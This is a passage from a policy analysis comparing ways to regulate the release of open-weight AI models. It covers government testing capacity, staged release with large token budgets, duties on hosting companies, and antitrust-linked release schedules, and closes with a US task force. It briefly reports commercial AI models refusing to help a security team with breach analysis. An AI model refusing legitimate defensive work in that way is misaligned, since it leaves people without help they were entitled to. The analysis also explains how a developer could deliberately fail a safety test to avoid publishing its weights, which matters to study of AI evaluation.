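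In April 2026 a new director of the centre left within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could change or play down findings to suit the industry, although others think the connection might bring the centre more money. A Chinese developer would have even less reason to send its unreleased weights to such a centre.

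The centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, nevertheless gained access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release through agreements announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. A newsletter article, AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, credits it with more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release.

Its assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days, which suggests that a 30-day review is feasible for one model, but reviewing many at once would be harder. At $2 million each, the American budget would cover five full assessments a year, while the stricter screen in the example required 29. Paying for 29 would take almost three-quarters of the British institute's budget. The actual cost per model should be lower, because a public tester can reuse its simulated networks and biology questions.

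More money would not immediately produce more testers. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She adds that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

The British institute is also vulnerable because most of the leading closed models are American. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, then dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The institute needs no such permission to test published weights, so its work on open models after release is more secure than its early access to closed ones.

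### Staged release with large token budgets

Developers can also widen access gradually and test the model at each stage. Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with a few customers using the model through an API, continues with monitored access for everyone, and may end with published weights. Before the last stage, users can fine-tune the model on the company's own servers. They get much of the freedom of open weights, but the company can still watch for abuse and cut them off. (Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.)

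Each stage helps different people prepare. Security teams with early access can find and fix weaknesses, vetted teams can fine-tune the model to build defensive tools, and safety researchers can study the weights under supervision. The company acknowledges that each time access widens, more people who might misuse the model can reach it, and that if the stages move slowly, defenders will be practising on outdated models.

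A staged rule could directly address the capability that users gain from more hardware. It could require B to test its model at 25, 50 and 100 million tokens per task. If the success rate still rose by more than two percentage points between 50 and 100 million tokens, the test would not have found the model's limit, and B would have to withhold the weights until a larger test did. At GLM-5.2's price, 100 runs of 400 million tokens each would cost about $18,400. The service stage would also give B evidence from customers, some of whom will spend more on a single task than any evaluator would.

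B would need servers to offer the model as a service. Renting ten eight-chip machines at the earlier price would cost about $230,000 for 60 days, though customers' payments might cover some or all of that. A university group that only wanted to share its results would find this stage a nuisance, so the rule should let a public tester or a commercial host run the service on the group's behalf.

A regulator could easily check that B had kept to the dates and done the tests, but specifying what should allow a model to advance is harder. Thinking Machines has not yet defined what evidence would justify the next stage or how to measure whether society is ready for it. In a 2024 report, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, described letting a government agency approve a model's licence at one of the stages, but criminals would ignore the licence. Some models might never reach the last stage.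 An article cited earlier, on whether open-weight models can ever be safe, suggests that developers might in future give certain weights only to verified users, which would effectively mean not publishing them.

### Duties on hosting and cloud companies

A government could exempt developers and regulate the companies that distribute and run their models. Hugging Face, for example, might have to hold a new large model for two weeks for testing. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks might have to see a test report before offering the model to customers, and then watch for abuse. The American rule on remote access to chips already requires data-centre suppliers to ask who the customers are.

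This is the only one of the six designs that would impose a legal duty affecting Chinese models without China's help. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to the site's figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. But Moonshot could post its weights on a Chinese site the same day, and a determined attacker would download them there. Withholding a model from the main American site would delay casual users most.

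There are also too many models to test them all. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face. Even at $400 per test, testing each one would cost about $60 million, and most are harmless adaptations. The duty would have to cover only new base models and the largest retrained versions, which would leave out the cheap modifications that remove safeguards.

Hosts might also pass the burden back to the developer. A host that needed a test report could refuse to list a model until its developer supplied one, and the developer would then have to pay for the tests under a contract instead of a statute. To prevent this, the law would have to let the host rely on a free public assessment.

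Customers would bear some of the burden. In July a trade group wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups, arguing that their commercial survival depended on access to foreign open-weight models, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Security teams can depend on these models too. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's security team during the July breach, the team finished its analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A rule that let a host offer a model to verified security staff during testing would avoid cutting them off.

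### Scheduled releases in return for antitrust protection

A proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank that favours free markets, would give the antitrust protection described earlier only to laboratories that published independently tested open-weight models on a schedule. The institute's *New Policy Memo* attributes the proposal to the scholars Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer.

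The protection could be valuable. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, if competing laboratories agree to slow development while safety research catches up, a court might see an illegal agreement to restrict output, and existing law only partly protects them. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination of this kind. The Manhattan Institute's version covers cooperation on safety and against theft and distillation, so it might not settle those suits.

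The exchange would produce more American open-weight models. Each would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its developer's trade secrets. The institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. If the best Chinese open model had a dangerous capability, a safe American one might not compete with it.

A laboratory that didn't want to give away a valuable model would benefit from failing the safety test, which developers normally want to pass. It could submit a version with a dangerous skill it could have removed, fail, and keep both the weights and the antitrust protection. The law could prevent this by suspending the protection until the laboratory published a model that passed, though that would put pressure on the evaluator to approve one.

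An earlier proposal, *Position* (2025), would require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a much smaller one distilled from it and trained with the same data and objectives. Its main aim is to let researchers study the small model and apply what they learn to the large one. A small model would probably pose less danger than the ones the Manhattan Institute has in mind, but would do less to compete with Chinese developers.

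Neither proposal would affect B, which has no frontier model and needs no antitrust protection. Chinese developers would also be unaffected, except that they might lose customers.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Can anyone act before release? | Foreign models | Capability from more hardware | Cost to a small developer | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger with a screen | Yes | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, if the screen uses large token budgets | About $14,000 for a cyber screen; more if the model fails it | Moderate: developers may hide abilities |
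| Notice and a copy of the weights | Yes, if the tester finishes in time | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, the tester sets the budget | About $900,000 for B's 30-day wait | Good for domestic developers |
| Public testing before release | Yes | Only if the developer agrees | Yes | The wait | Good for domestic developers |
| Public testing after release | No | Yes | Yes, and testers can repeat it | None | Needs no cooperation |
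| Staged release | Yes | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, with the best evidence | About $230,000 for servers, less sales | Good for dates, poor for readiness |
| Duties on hosts | Partly | Yes, on regulated hosts | Only if the tests allow for it | None directly, but hosts may pass costs on | Good for large hosts, none for private copies |
| Scheduled release | Yes | No | Depends on the evaluator | None, since B would not take part | Good, through loss of the protection |

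Several of these designs could be combined. B could run the cyber screen as soon as it finished training. If any of the 300 runs succeeded, B would send the weights to a public tester and sell access to the model during the 30-day review. B's own costs would be modest, and some revenue would make the wait easier. B could release a model that passed the screen immediately.

Someone would still need the power to act on the result. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not cover B, so if the public tester found that B's model could take over company networks, officials could ask B to delay publication but could not use the bill to require it. For developers that the bill does cover, Mowshowitz notes that it gives enforcement to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department and leaves CAISI out. The under secretary could still act on the tester's findings if they arrived promptly, but the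 bill would work badly if that official did not want to act.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration is due to make recommendations on AI oversight early in 2027. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials named after his preferred term for AI, and gave it 120 days. The deadline is 1 February if the 120 days began with the announcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, instead counts from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February.

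Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology chief. It has committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It commissioned the president's science advisers to study cyber risks, biological risks and "model control and accountability". CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that David Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, will lead the study.

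The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, which suggests he expects to rely on existing law. But MeriTalk reported that, in remarks on 17 October, he also said the group is considering mandatory incident reports. Like other reporting duties, such a rule would suit closed models better than open ones.

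Scott Kupor, the personnel chief and a vice chair of the group, says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that developers must test their products before release and that the group is considering how the government could independently verify their safety claims. That verification would need testers, so a recommendation to enlarge CAISI's budget would matter for several of the six designs, even if the group proposed no new duty for open-weight developers.
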